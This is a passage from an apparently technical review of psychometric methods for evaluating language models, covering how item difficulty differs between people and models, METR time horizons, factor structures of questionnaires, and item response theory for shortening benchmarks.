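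Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied this idea to two tests. One was a chemistry test with 22 items, which 931 high-school students had taken. The other was the 40-item mathematical part of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 candidates. The researchers gave both tests as PDF files, including the figures, to six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran each chatbot 20 times. For each item they fitted

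$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R\,G$$

$P$ is the chance of success on the item, $R$ is the number of other items the test-taker got right, and $G$ is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If $\beta_3$ is 0 and $\beta_2$ is −1.4, a chatbot's odds of success are about a quarter of an equally able person's at every level of ability. If $\beta_3$ is not 0, the gap changes with ability and can reverse.

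The two groups had similar averages on the chemistry test, 71 percent for the students and 76 percent for the chatbots, but they failed different items:

| Item | Students | Chatbots | What the item requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting diagrams of particles in a solution |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Comparing gas volumes, using a condition that the wording only implies |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking a concentration through several steps |
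| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying the conservation of matter to a whole experiment |

Across all 22 items, the published success rates of students and chatbots correlate at about −0.07. With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, but on this test, the order of difficulty for these chatbots is very unlikely to closely match the order for students.

The regression flagged ten items on each test. Zeinfeld and colleagues also used the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares the groups within bands of similar total score and combines the results into one odds ratio. This method also flagged all 20 of those items, but each in the opposite direction. On item 6, for instance, it showed an advantage for the chatbots. They treat the method as noisy and rely on the regression. Noise is very unlikely to reverse all 20 results, so a swapped label somewhere in the analysis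 seems more likely. The regression's directions are the plausible ones because they match the raw success rates, and the two groups have similar averages.

To estimate how many false alarms the regression produces, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. The regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three items, all of which barely correlated with the rest of the test. But the students were separate people, while the chatbot group was six systems run many times each. Because twenty runs of one chatbot share its peculiarities, the real results are less certain than this check suggests.

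The comparison also depends on what "equal ability" means. If every item were equally harder for chatbots, the regression would find no DIF, and the chatbots would appear less able. When nearly half the items on a test function differently for the two groups, the score on the remaining items is no longer a neutral way to match the groups. Dhar and colleagues report that even among language models alone, translating an item can shift the chance of success by about 22 percentage points on average.

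Some researchers use the mismatch between what people and language models find difficult to detect AI-generated answers. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) builds on statistics that examiners already use to catch guessing and cheating. These statistics flag answers that fit badly with a candidate's estimated ability, so they would also flag a chatbot that fails an easy item and passes a hard one.

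### Are items that are hard for people hard for language models?

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, examined whether language models could stand in for the people who try out new exam questions. They used 549 questions from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and 504 reading questions for learners of English. For each question, they knew what share of people had answered correctly.

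They gave the questions to 18 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They asked each question four times, moving the options so that each appeared once in every position, and averaged the results. People's answers were spread across the options much more evenly than large language models' probabilities, so the researchers flattened the probabilities by raising a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. They chose the temperature that best fitted the human answers to the same questions, so the results are a best case for how closely the models match people.

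The probability that language models assigned to the correct answer correlated most strongly with the human success rate on the lowest level of English reading questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Correlations were generally lower on the school tests. In a second analysis, which used response curves fitted to pupils' answers, some models were significantly more confident on the history questions that nine- and ten-year-olds found harder. Neither the size nor the family of a model made a clear difference.

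For comparison, suppose a group's success rates vary across questions around 65 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and one student's chance on every question equals the group's success rate. That student's right and wrong answers would correlate at only about 0.31 with the success rates, because each answer is a single draw. A language model's probabilities don't have this randomness, so they should correlate more strongly than one student's answers, and on the best set they did. But the correlations are still well below what a test maker would need to replace a trial with hundreds of people.

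In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguished how hard a language model estimates an item to be for students from how often language models themselves fail it. They tested 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The difficulty data for all four came from real candidates, although the SAT gave only three levels (easy, medium and hard).

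For the estimates, each language model saw the question and the correct answer and rated the difficulty. For the failures, it had to answer without help, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the response matrix of all 21. The rank correlations with difficulty for people were:

| Exam | Estimates, average language model | Estimates, best language model | Language models' own failures | Items that at least 90% of language models solved |
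|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 76% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 36% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 46% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 55% |

Li and colleagues write that language models' failures agree with human difficulty even less than their difficulty estimates do. This is true of the best estimators, but the average model's estimates agreed with human difficulty no better than the failures did. Having only three SAT difficulty levels can't explain the low correlations, because a perfect ordering of the items would still have a correlation of about 0.94 with three equal groups.

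High scores better explain part of the mismatch. Three-quarters of the medical items were each solved by at least 19 of the 21 language models, so those items differ by at most two failures and their order is mostly chance. On a harder medical exam, difficulty for models might match difficulty for students more closely. But even on this exam, the models did almost as well on the third of items that students found hardest as they did overall, with 70 percent of those items each solved by at least 90 percent of models. On SAT mathematics, the corresponding shares were 32 percent of the hardest items and 55 percent of all items, so items that are hard for students are more often hard for language models on that test.

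Many items were hard for people but easy for language models, and very few were the reverse. On all four exams, at most 1.3 percent of the items were easy for students but failed by more than half of the language models. The chemistry test had more items that were easy for students but hard for chatbots, probably because the chatbots had to read diagrams.

Li and colleagues found that the more capable language models agreed with one another about which items students would find hard more than they agreed with the students' results. They also tended to underestimate how hard the items were. Asking them to judge as a weak, average or strong student changed the estimates unpredictably, but averaging the estimates from these roles and the original prompt raised GPT-5's correlation with the students' results from 0.34 to 0.47. When the models had to answer the items as a weak student, their accuracy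 usually changed by less than a percentage point, so the prompt generally did not make them perform like weak students.

In Li and colleagues' study, a language model's ratings of how hard items are for students were nearly unrelated to which items the model itself got wrong. It rated an item it got wrong as harder than one it got right 56 percent of the time, when chance would be 50 percent. Li and colleagues also conclude that language models can't foresee their own mistakes, but the result doesn't show this, because the ratings were supposed to be about students. A language model that correctly knew that students struggle with drug names, and that it doesn't, would also score near 50 percent.

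These gaps would affect decisions about a real test. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and generated answers to a four-category questionnaire about computers and mobile devices. On the computer part, 21.5 percent of the human answers were in the lowest category, compared with 0.18 percent of the language model's. A test maker relying on the generated answers would have merged the two lowest categories and added only harder items, while one relying on the human answers would have kept all four categories and added both easier and harder items.

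*HUME* (2025) compared people with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.52, but with so few cases the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Agreement on whole tasks is also weak evidence of agreement on the items within them.

### Human time as a difficulty scale

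METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as its difficulty. Its response model for the chance that a language model completes a task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $h$ is the language model's 50 percent time horizon, the value of $t$ at which it succeeds half the time. This is a logistic response model with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. The slope $\beta$ varies by language model, not by item as in the two-parameter response model.

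On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. These two values fix the whole curve. The odds of success at 80 percent are 4 to 1, so $(289/27)^\beta = 4$ and $\beta$ is about 0.58. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5, which gives:

| Human time | Chance of failure on the fitted curve |
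|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.5% |
| 4 minutes | 7.6% |
| 27 minutes | 20% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 67% |

The same curve reaches a 1 percent failure rate only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. All of these rates are estimates from the fitted curve, not direct counts of failures. The curve has one slope for tasks of all lengths, so if success falls steeply with length among long tasks and hardly at all among short ones, the curve will overstate the failure rate on one-minute tasks. An evaluator who needs to know how often Claude Opus 4.5 fails one-minute tasks has to count those failures directly.

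Which of two language models does better can also depend on task length. If another model had a 50 percent horizon of 200 minutes and a slope of 1, its 80 percent horizon would be 50 minutes. It would be worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on five-hour tasks and better on half-hour ones. But the order of task difficulty can't change between models, because the formula makes longer tasks harder for all of them. METR's curve assumes this common order, so it can't be evidence for it.

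The evidence has to come from how closely models' success follows the time people take on the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and reported that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83 percent of the variance in tasks' average success rates. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91, far stronger than any correlation found on the exams.

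Much of the difference comes from the range of difficulty. METR's tasks run from a few seconds to many hours, while the questions on one exam are written for candidates of roughly similar ability. If the logarithms of the task times were only a quarter as spread out, and the scatter around the line stayed the same, human time would account for about 23 percent of the variance, a correlation of about −0.48. This is close to the best values for single exams. A scale can therefore separate one-minute tasks from one-day tasks well but still rank two tasks that each take about an hour poorly.

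An average over language models can also hide differences between them. The time a task takes is only part of what makes it hard for people. A specialist may need ten seconds to name a rare disease that most people could never name, while copying out a long table can take an hour but requires almost no skill.

The time-horizon measure has become less useful for the strongest systems, because it needs tasks that they fail. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR revised its task set in January 2026.

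### Rating what an item demands

Difficulty can also be estimated from an item's content, before anyone has answered it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, uses written rubrics for 18 scales, covering demands such as reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. For each scale, a language model compares the item with the description of each level and assigns a number. Because a model does the rating, the method can cover thousands of items.

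The same scales then measure the test-takers. If a language model succeeds less often on items that require a higher level of reasoning, its reasoning ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile with one ability score per scale instead of a single total.

Such a profile can explain the medical exam results. A question about an obscure enzyme may require a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, so it is hard for a student who has never read about the enzyme and easy for a language model that has. A word problem with many steps and little specialised content might be hard for both. An item's overall difficulty could therefore differ between people and language models even though it requires the same knowledge and reasoning of both.

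The researchers applied the scales to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a program to predict from an item's ratings whether a given language model would answer it correctly. It predicted better than programs that used embeddings of the item's text or a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. This last result matters most because new items have no answers from which to estimate their difficulty.

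Good prediction shows that the ratings contain information about what is hard for language models, but not that a level means the same for people. The program learns how much weight to give each scale from language models' results, and the weights might be very different if it learned from people's results. Testing whether a level means the same for both groups would require people and language models to answer the same rated items. The scales would satisfy measurement invariance if people and language models with the same profile succeeded equally often.

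Zhou and colleagues found that success falls as items look harder to people, which supports a looser connection. But the difficulty ratings came from a language model, which may be a weakness, since Li and colleagues found that language models judge students' difficulties badly. That result doesn't refute the ratings, because matching a question to a written description, as the rater did, is easier than imagining a struggling student. It is still a reason to check the ratings against those of human raters.

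### Comparing factor structures

If an ability scale carries over from people to language models, the tests should also relate to the ability in the same way. Written with its average included, the one-factor formula for the score on test $j$ in group $g$ is

$$X_j = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}F + \varepsilon_j$$

The intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability $F$ is 0. Comparing scores between groups requires equal loadings $\lambda$ and equal intercepts. Suppose that on an arithmetic test each unit of ability adds 10 points in both groups, but the intercept is 60 for people and 80 for language models. A person who scores 80 then has an ability of 2, but a language model with the same score has an ability of 0. The test's correlations with other tests are the same in both groups, so an analyst who compared only the factor structures would find perfect agreement.

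The positive manifold that people and language models share is an even weaker form of agreement, because it doesn't require equal intercepts or equal loadings.

Most direct comparisons of factor structure use personality questionnaires, which have no right or wrong answers, so they are more relevant to the method of comparison than to ability. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* used a 50-item questionnaire for the "Big Five", the five broad traits that psychologists find in people's answers. The language models' answers did not reproduce these five factors, and the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

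That habit of agreeing can produce a factor by itself. In people, answers to the two statements correlate negatively. If some language models agree with everything more readily than others, the answers correlate positively, and the analysis finds a factor that reflects how readily each model agrees. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues found the same problem with another Big Five questionnaire. Answers shifted towards agreement by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and the factor structure found in people fitted badly even where the items for a trait looked consistent with one another.

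Other questionnaires give similar results. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025), a questionnaire distinguished four styles of humour in people, and different subsamples of people agreed closely. None of the six language models reproduced those four styles. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used language models as survey respondents. On all four questionnaires, the general factor accounted for more of the common variance than it did in people, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. The simulated respondents were more uniform than people and answered questions that people distinguish as if they were about the same thing.

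A language model can know how human traits go together without its own answers following the same structure. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 language models saw 272 people's answers to one psychological scale and predicted the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales and exaggerated them. The people's answers made the predictions differ from person to person, and the models supplied that knowledge of human traits, so the correlations don't show that the models' own answers follow the human structure.

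### Can a few language models sampled many times replace many people?

Studies of people and of language models can have the same number of rows but very different samples. A human study might have 1,000 people with one row each, while a language model study might have five models with 200 runs each. Correlations in the language model data then reflect both differences among the five models and variation between runs of the same model.

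When scores are standardised, the pooled correlation between two scores is approximately

$$r = s\,r_B + (1-s)\,r_W$$

where $s$ is the share of variance that lies between language models, assumed here to be the same for both scores. $r_B$ is the correlation between their true averages, and $r_W$ is the correlation across runs of the same language model. *Personality Without Persons?* found that differences between language models made up only 3 percent of the variance in Big Five scores. With $s$ = 0.03, $r_B$ = 0.9 and $r_W$ = 0.1, the pooled correlation is 0.12. The strong relation between the language models has almost disappeared, and a factor analysis of the pooled table would mainly describe whatever changes from one run to the next. That may be random word choice, a reworded prompt or an assigned persona.

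Averaging over more runs makes the scores more reliable. When 3 percent of the variance is between language models, an average over 20 runs has a reliability of about 0.38, and one over 200 runs about 0.86. But five language models have only five average profiles, and four dimensions are always enough to describe five profiles exactly, regardless of how many questions the test has or what they measure. More runs therefore could not reveal five separate traits in such a sample.

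An analyst can also examine each language model separately, as *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) does with a questionnaire on how students manage their own learning. In theory, people's answers follow five factors. The recommended number of factors was four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. These factors describe variation within one system rather than differences between test-takers, so comparing their number could not prove a common structure or clearly refute one.

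The nearest equivalent to a human sample is a large set of language models, with each model's responses averaged into one row of data. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used 50 language models and 45 human questionnaires, and the first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance between models. In a table of that size, it would account for only about 8 percent if the questionnaires were unrelated. Language models therefore differ along a strong common dimension in how they answer questionnaires. But including closely related models in the sample can create or strengthen such a dimension, and its strength alone doesn't show that it is a human trait.

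Studies of benchmark scores come closer to a fair comparison because they use hundreds of language models, but few people have taken the same benchmarks. To compare loadings and intercepts directly, researchers would need to give the same ability tests to a large sample of people and a large, varied sample of language models. This would also show whether language models' scores are still more highly correlated than people's when both groups answer the same items.

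### The argument against human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat a language model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. One reason is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular group, such as English-speaking adults from 18 to 89, which doesn't include language models. The test's factor loadings and item difficulties may therefore be wrong for a model, even though the test still produces a score.

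The trait itself may also fail to carry over. Psychologists developed ideas such as extraversion to describe regular differences among people, who have bodies and live among others. Language models may differ from one another in other ways, so even if every difficulty matched, the score might stand for something else. Sühr and colleagues accept a human test only after researchers have validated both the trait and the response model again for language models.

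The difficulty results support the argument about populations. Rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 between item difficulty for people and language models' failures are far too low to justify reusing human item parameters. A language model that scores like an average medical student on the licensing exam may still fail different questions than such a student would, and it may not do as well on questions outside the exam.

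The best reply is that researchers can use questions written by people without using difficulty estimates from human test-takers. They can give the questions to hundreds of language models and estimate every difficulty from the models' answers. This removes the population mismatch, and most of the studies of a general factor do it. Researchers can then also make a more modest claim about what a score means. A mathematics problem has a correct answer whoever solves it, so they can use a score to measure how often a language model solves problems of that kind without attributing a human trait to the model.

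This reply works for ability tests but not for most personality tests. A statement such as "I like to go to parties" has no correct answer, and it assumes that the respondent can go to parties. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses this example and leaves open whether language models need different tests or have no stable dispositions to measure.

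Writing new tests for language models doesn't solve the problem by itself either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire made for language models, and the models' descriptions of themselves still differed from their behavior. Like a borrowed test, a new one needs evidence that its scores predict how language models behave outside the test.

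To test whether an ability scale carries over from people to language models, researchers could select nurses and language models with the same score on a drug-calculation exam and give both groups the same realistic prescriptions to check. If the two groups made about the same number of mistakes, the exam score would carry over for that job, even if the groups had missed different exam questions.

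## Why can item response theory predict scores when its assumptions fail?

Developers mainly use item response theory (IRT) to shorten large benchmarks, which are expensive to run. An IRT model fitted to other language models' answers can select a few hundred items or fewer from which to estimate a score on thousands. The estimates are often within a point or two of the full score, even when the benchmark measures several abilities or answers to different items remain correlated after accounting for ability. They can be this accurate because a total score is much easier to predict than the individual answers behind it.

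### Short tests that reproduce long ones

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 items to 858, less than 3 percent. They used the answers of more than 5,000 language models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and set aside a tenth of the models for testing. After dropping items that nearly every model passed or that had no relation to the total score, they used random search to find 350 items per benchmark that predicted the full score well. They fitted item response models with one ability per benchmark to these items and kept the items that were most informative at each level of ability. They then used regression to predict the full score from results on the short test.

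Kipnis and colleagues used all six short tests to predict held-out language models' scores on each benchmark, with a root mean square error of 1.24 percentage points. For the average of all six benchmarks, the error was 0.58 points. When they predicted a benchmark from its own short test alone, the average error was 1.6 points. The other five tests help because scores on the six benchmarks correlate at 0.57 to 0.96, so they can partly correct for a lucky or unlucky result on the sixth.

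Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, gave each language model its own set of items. As in some computerised exams for people, the next item depends on the answers so far. The program picks the item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate, which under the two-parameter response model is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

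$P_j(\theta)$ is the chance that a language model of ability $\theta$ passes item $j$. If the item's discrimination $a_j$ is 2, its information is 1 for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The information falls to 0.07 for a model that is 2 units more able, because that model passes the item 98 percent of the time and its answer adds almost nothing to the estimate of its ability.

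Hofmann and colleagues estimated item parameters from 102 language models, using the same six benchmarks as *metabench*. They then tested the method on checkpoints, copies of a language model saved at successive stages of training, from six training runs. To judge a method, they compared the rank it gave a checkpoint on one benchmark with the checkpoint's rank by plain accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill, such as ARC and MMLU. The average distance between the two ranks was:

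| Items per benchmark | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 50 items, much of the improvement comes from scoring the same kind of random sample by estimated ability instead of accuracy. With 500 items, the three methods give nearly the same results, so by this measure the response model mainly reduces noise in very short tests.

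Adaptive selection more than halved how much scores jumped from one checkpoint to the next. On Hofmann and colleagues' measure, this variation was 10.2 with 500 random items scored by accuracy, 10.9 with 500 random items scored by ability, and 4.9 with 500 adaptively selected items. The adaptive test also avoided almost all mislabelled MMLU questions, with about one per 100 sessions of 100 items, compared with 75 under random selection. It avoids them by skipping items with low discrimination, so it would also skip valid items that stronger language models fail.

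Predicting single answers is harder. In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025, for AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues analysed 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They fitted a four-parameter response model, using one small neural network to estimate abilities and another to estimate the item parameters. It correctly predicted whether held-out answers were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 72 percent when they fitted it by conventional methods. The published figures imply that 58 to 78 percent of those answers were right, so always predicting a right answer would have been correct that often.

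They also split the held-out answers in half and ranked the 12 language models on each half. Their method gave the same ranking on both halves, while the conventional methods ordered one to three of the 66 model pairs differently. The conventional methods' rankings were therefore nearly stable, even though these methods predicted single answers less well.

### How far random sampling gets

A random sample of items predicts a total without any theory of ability. If a language model gets 80 of 100 randomly chosen items right, the standard error of its estimated score on the whole benchmark is

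$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. With 1,000 items it is 1.3 points. The items could measure fifty unrelated skills, and strong language models could fail the ones that weak ones pass, and the estimate would be just as good.

A regression on other language models' scores can improve on this. If a random sample contains many hard items, nearly every language model scores lower on it than on the full benchmark, and the regression can correct for that. Suppose a language model has a 0.95 chance of success on half of the items and a 0.45 chance on the other half, for an overall score of 70 percent. With 143 items, the average length of the short tests in *metabench*, the standard error is 3.8 points without the correction and about 3.2 with it. The correction works only if roughly the same items are hard for different language models, but it doesn't require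 an ability scale.

Kipnis and colleagues compared their chosen items with 10,000 random subsets of the same size, fitting a separate regression to each. The median error of the random subsets was below 3 points on every benchmark. The best random subsets had an average error of 1.74 points, compared with 1.60 for the items chosen with response models. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the best random subsets would need about a fifth more items to match the chosen ones. The gain over a typical random subset is larger. Response models therefore help find good short tests, but random subsets provide most of the accuracy without them.

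### How new were the test-takers?

Predictions also succeed because the language models used to test them resemble those used to fit the item response model. The *metabench* data came from 1,355 users who had submitted 6,875 language models, about five each, and many were fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Kipnis and colleagues split the language models at random within score levels. If one of five near copies is in the test group, there is a more than 99.9 percent chance that at least one of the other four is outside it. They acknowledge that, in the extreme case, this is like analysing a test taken by "several batches of clones".

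In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, the same 12 language models supplied both the fitted and the held-out answers, so the 80 percent accuracy doesn't measure how well item response theory predicts a new model's answers. Hofmann and colleagues ran a stricter test by leaving the six test models and their relatives out of the fit, but the models in both groups were trained only to predict text, without later training to follow instructions.

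Zhou, Huang and colleagues write that unidimensionality and monotonicity generally hold for language model benchmarks, and cite *metabench* among their evidence. But *metabench* mainly shows that a response model with one ability per benchmark predicts totals well, which it could do even if either assumption were false. Comparing predictions with those of more complex response models doesn't show whether the assumptions hold either. Hofmann and colleagues found that response models with several abilities gave worse results than those with one, but with only 102 language models, a more realistic response model can predict worse because it has more numbers to estimate.

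### Three uses, with stronger assumptions each time

| Use | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Estimating a total on the same kind of items | The items are a random sample, or the short test relates to the full one in the same way for the new language model as for those in the fit |
| Predicting one answer | The item's curve is right for this particular language model, and the abilities in the response model cover what the item requires |
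| Extrapolating to a new kind of system or task | The same ability governs the new answers, and the item parameters keep their values in the new group |

All three uses can start from the same scores and still be wrong by different amounts. For example, a response model might predict that a language model has a 0.7 chance of passing every item in a benchmark with 500 recall items and 500 reasoning items. If the language model actually passes every recall item and has a 0.4 chance of passing each reasoning item, the predicted and expected totals are both 700, because the errors on the two kinds of item cancel out.

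The errors no longer cancel when the response model predicts single answers. It predicts success on every item and is right 70 percent of the time. An analyst who knew about the two kinds of item would predict failure only on the reasoning items and be right 80 percent of the time. On a new benchmark with only reasoning items, the response model would predict a score of 70 percent, but the language model would score about 40 percent.

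To estimate a total score, a short test must keep the full test's mix of items, but it doesn't need unidimensionality, monotonicity or a common item order. In the BIG-Bench Hard task where one language model passed every "Yes" item and no "No" item, a short test with the original proportions would reproduce the model's total, while one with mostly "Yes" items would give it a very high score.

Predicting a single answer requires measurement invariance, at least among the language models concerned, because two models of equal ability must have the same chance of answering the item correctly. High accuracy is only weak evidence of invariance, and moderate accuracy does little to rule it out, because even a perfect response model can predict only about 80 percent of a language model's answers to items it has a 0.8 chance of getting right. A more informative test is whether about 70 percent of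 the answers given a 0.7 chance of being correct turn out correct, in every family of language models and for every type of item.

The chapter *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives an example of extrapolation. Going from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability" means claiming that the score also applies to differently worded items, other formats and real use. The standard error of that score is about 1.6 percentage points. Asking 50,000 questions of the same kind would reduce it to about 0.2 points but provide no evidence about the other formats.

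Even comparing language models that took different items, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, involves some extrapolation, because the item difficulties must be right for all the models. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a simulation study of this problem, reports that IRT recovers the true ranking in sparse data where simple averages fail. But it generated its simulated answers with the two-parameter response model itself, so it presents the result as a comparison of estimation methods and leaves open whether real benchmarks fit that response model.

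Language models stronger than those used to fit the response model cause a different problem. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items none of the fitted language models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives a stronger model these items, and a fixed response model can't distinguish how hard they are. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new results. An entirely new task has no answers to fit, so a forecast must use something else, such as the content ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

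An estimated ability is also harder to check than a predicted accuracy. An evaluator can check the accuracy by running the whole benchmark, but no set of answers reveals the ability directly, because ability is defined within a particular response model, as *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out. For example, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that 41 HellaSwag items gave abilities within 0.157 units, on average, of those from the whole item bank. Both sets of estimates rely on the same response model, so they could share its mistakes even when they agree.

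### Few language models and many items

Even if every assumption held, the estimates could still be poor. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* using simulated answers, for which the true abilities and item parameters are known. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated response matrices under three common response models, and tried to recover the true values in 18,000 conditions.

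They compared four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, and variational inference is a faster approximation. The fourth was a neural estimator of the kind used in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. The classical tools could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Benchmark data often have both problems, with few models whose abilities may be skewed or clustered.

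Results on real data are similar. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran a standard program based on marginal maximum likelihood on the answers of 2,211 language models to six benchmarks. It reached a solution on the two smallest, with 541 and 756 items, but not on the other four, which had 1,192 to 12,032. In their simulations, a popular program that uses variational inference was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. Their own method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest competitor on the six benchmarks, but it forces every discrimination to be zero or positive, so it can't reveal inverse items.

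How many language models are enough depends on the purpose, but a simple calculation gives a lower limit. If the Rasch model is exactly right and the abilities are already known, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_j) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}}$$

where the sum runs over the language models. If their abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the result is:

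| Independent language models | Item that half of them pass | Item that 5 percent of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | Often no finite estimate |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

With 12 language models, the estimated difficulty of even a medium item has an error of more than half a standard deviation of ability. If an item's true pass rate is 5 percent, there is a 54 percent chance that none of the 12 models passes it, and its estimated difficulty is then infinite unless the software pulls the estimate towards a preset value. Estimating discrimination takes more models than estimating difficulty. When some models are near copies of others, the data also contain fewer independent test-takers than rows.

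Adding items does little to improve estimates of item parameters, because each new item has its own parameters to estimate. Kipnis and colleagues write that stable item parameters need many test-takers per item, while precise abilities need many items per test-taker. Benchmarks usually have plenty of items, but the number of models tested can be small. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 160,000 items in which the number of language models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

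Poor item estimates can also distort the ranking. The two-parameter response model gives more weight to items with high discrimination, so if the discrimination estimates are mostly noise, the weights are too. In that case, ranking by plain accuracy is safer.

When language models cluster at a few ability levels, the fitted curve can also be wrong between the clusters, and adding more models of the same kinds would not fix this. Suppose half of the sample has an ability of −2 and the other half an ability of 2, and an item's pass rates in the two groups are 20 and 80 percent. A two-parameter curve with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.69 matches both rates. It predicts a 50 percent chance of passing at an ability of 0, but the true chance there could be 30 or 70 percent, and the error would go undetected because the sample has no language models at that ability.

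*Lost in Benchmarks?* combines several of these conditions. Its 12 language models include eight strong ones and four that Zhou, Huang and colleagues added because they were weak. The response model has four parameters for each of 41,871 items, or one parameter for every three answers, before any answers are set aside for testing. When the researchers refitted the response model to random subsets of the items, the difficulties correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones. But every refit used answers from the same 12 language models, so the result doesn't show that 12 different ones would give similar difficulties.

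This uncertainty affects one of their main conclusions, that current benchmarks lack items hard enough for the best systems. They found few items with a difficulty above 1, while DeepSeek-V3 had an ability above 3. But when all 12 language models fail an item, a four-parameter curve can fit the results equally well with a high difficulty or with a ceiling near zero. The fit may therefore have given some very hard items a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty.

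### Checks before relying on an estimate

A benchmark user can begin with the response matrix. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) scores each item by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The score is 1 when half of the answers are right, 0.36 at 90 percent and 0.04 at 99 percent. If most items score near zero, adding more such items will hardly help separate the language models. The paper also counts inversions, in which the stronger of two language models does worse on an item than the weaker one.

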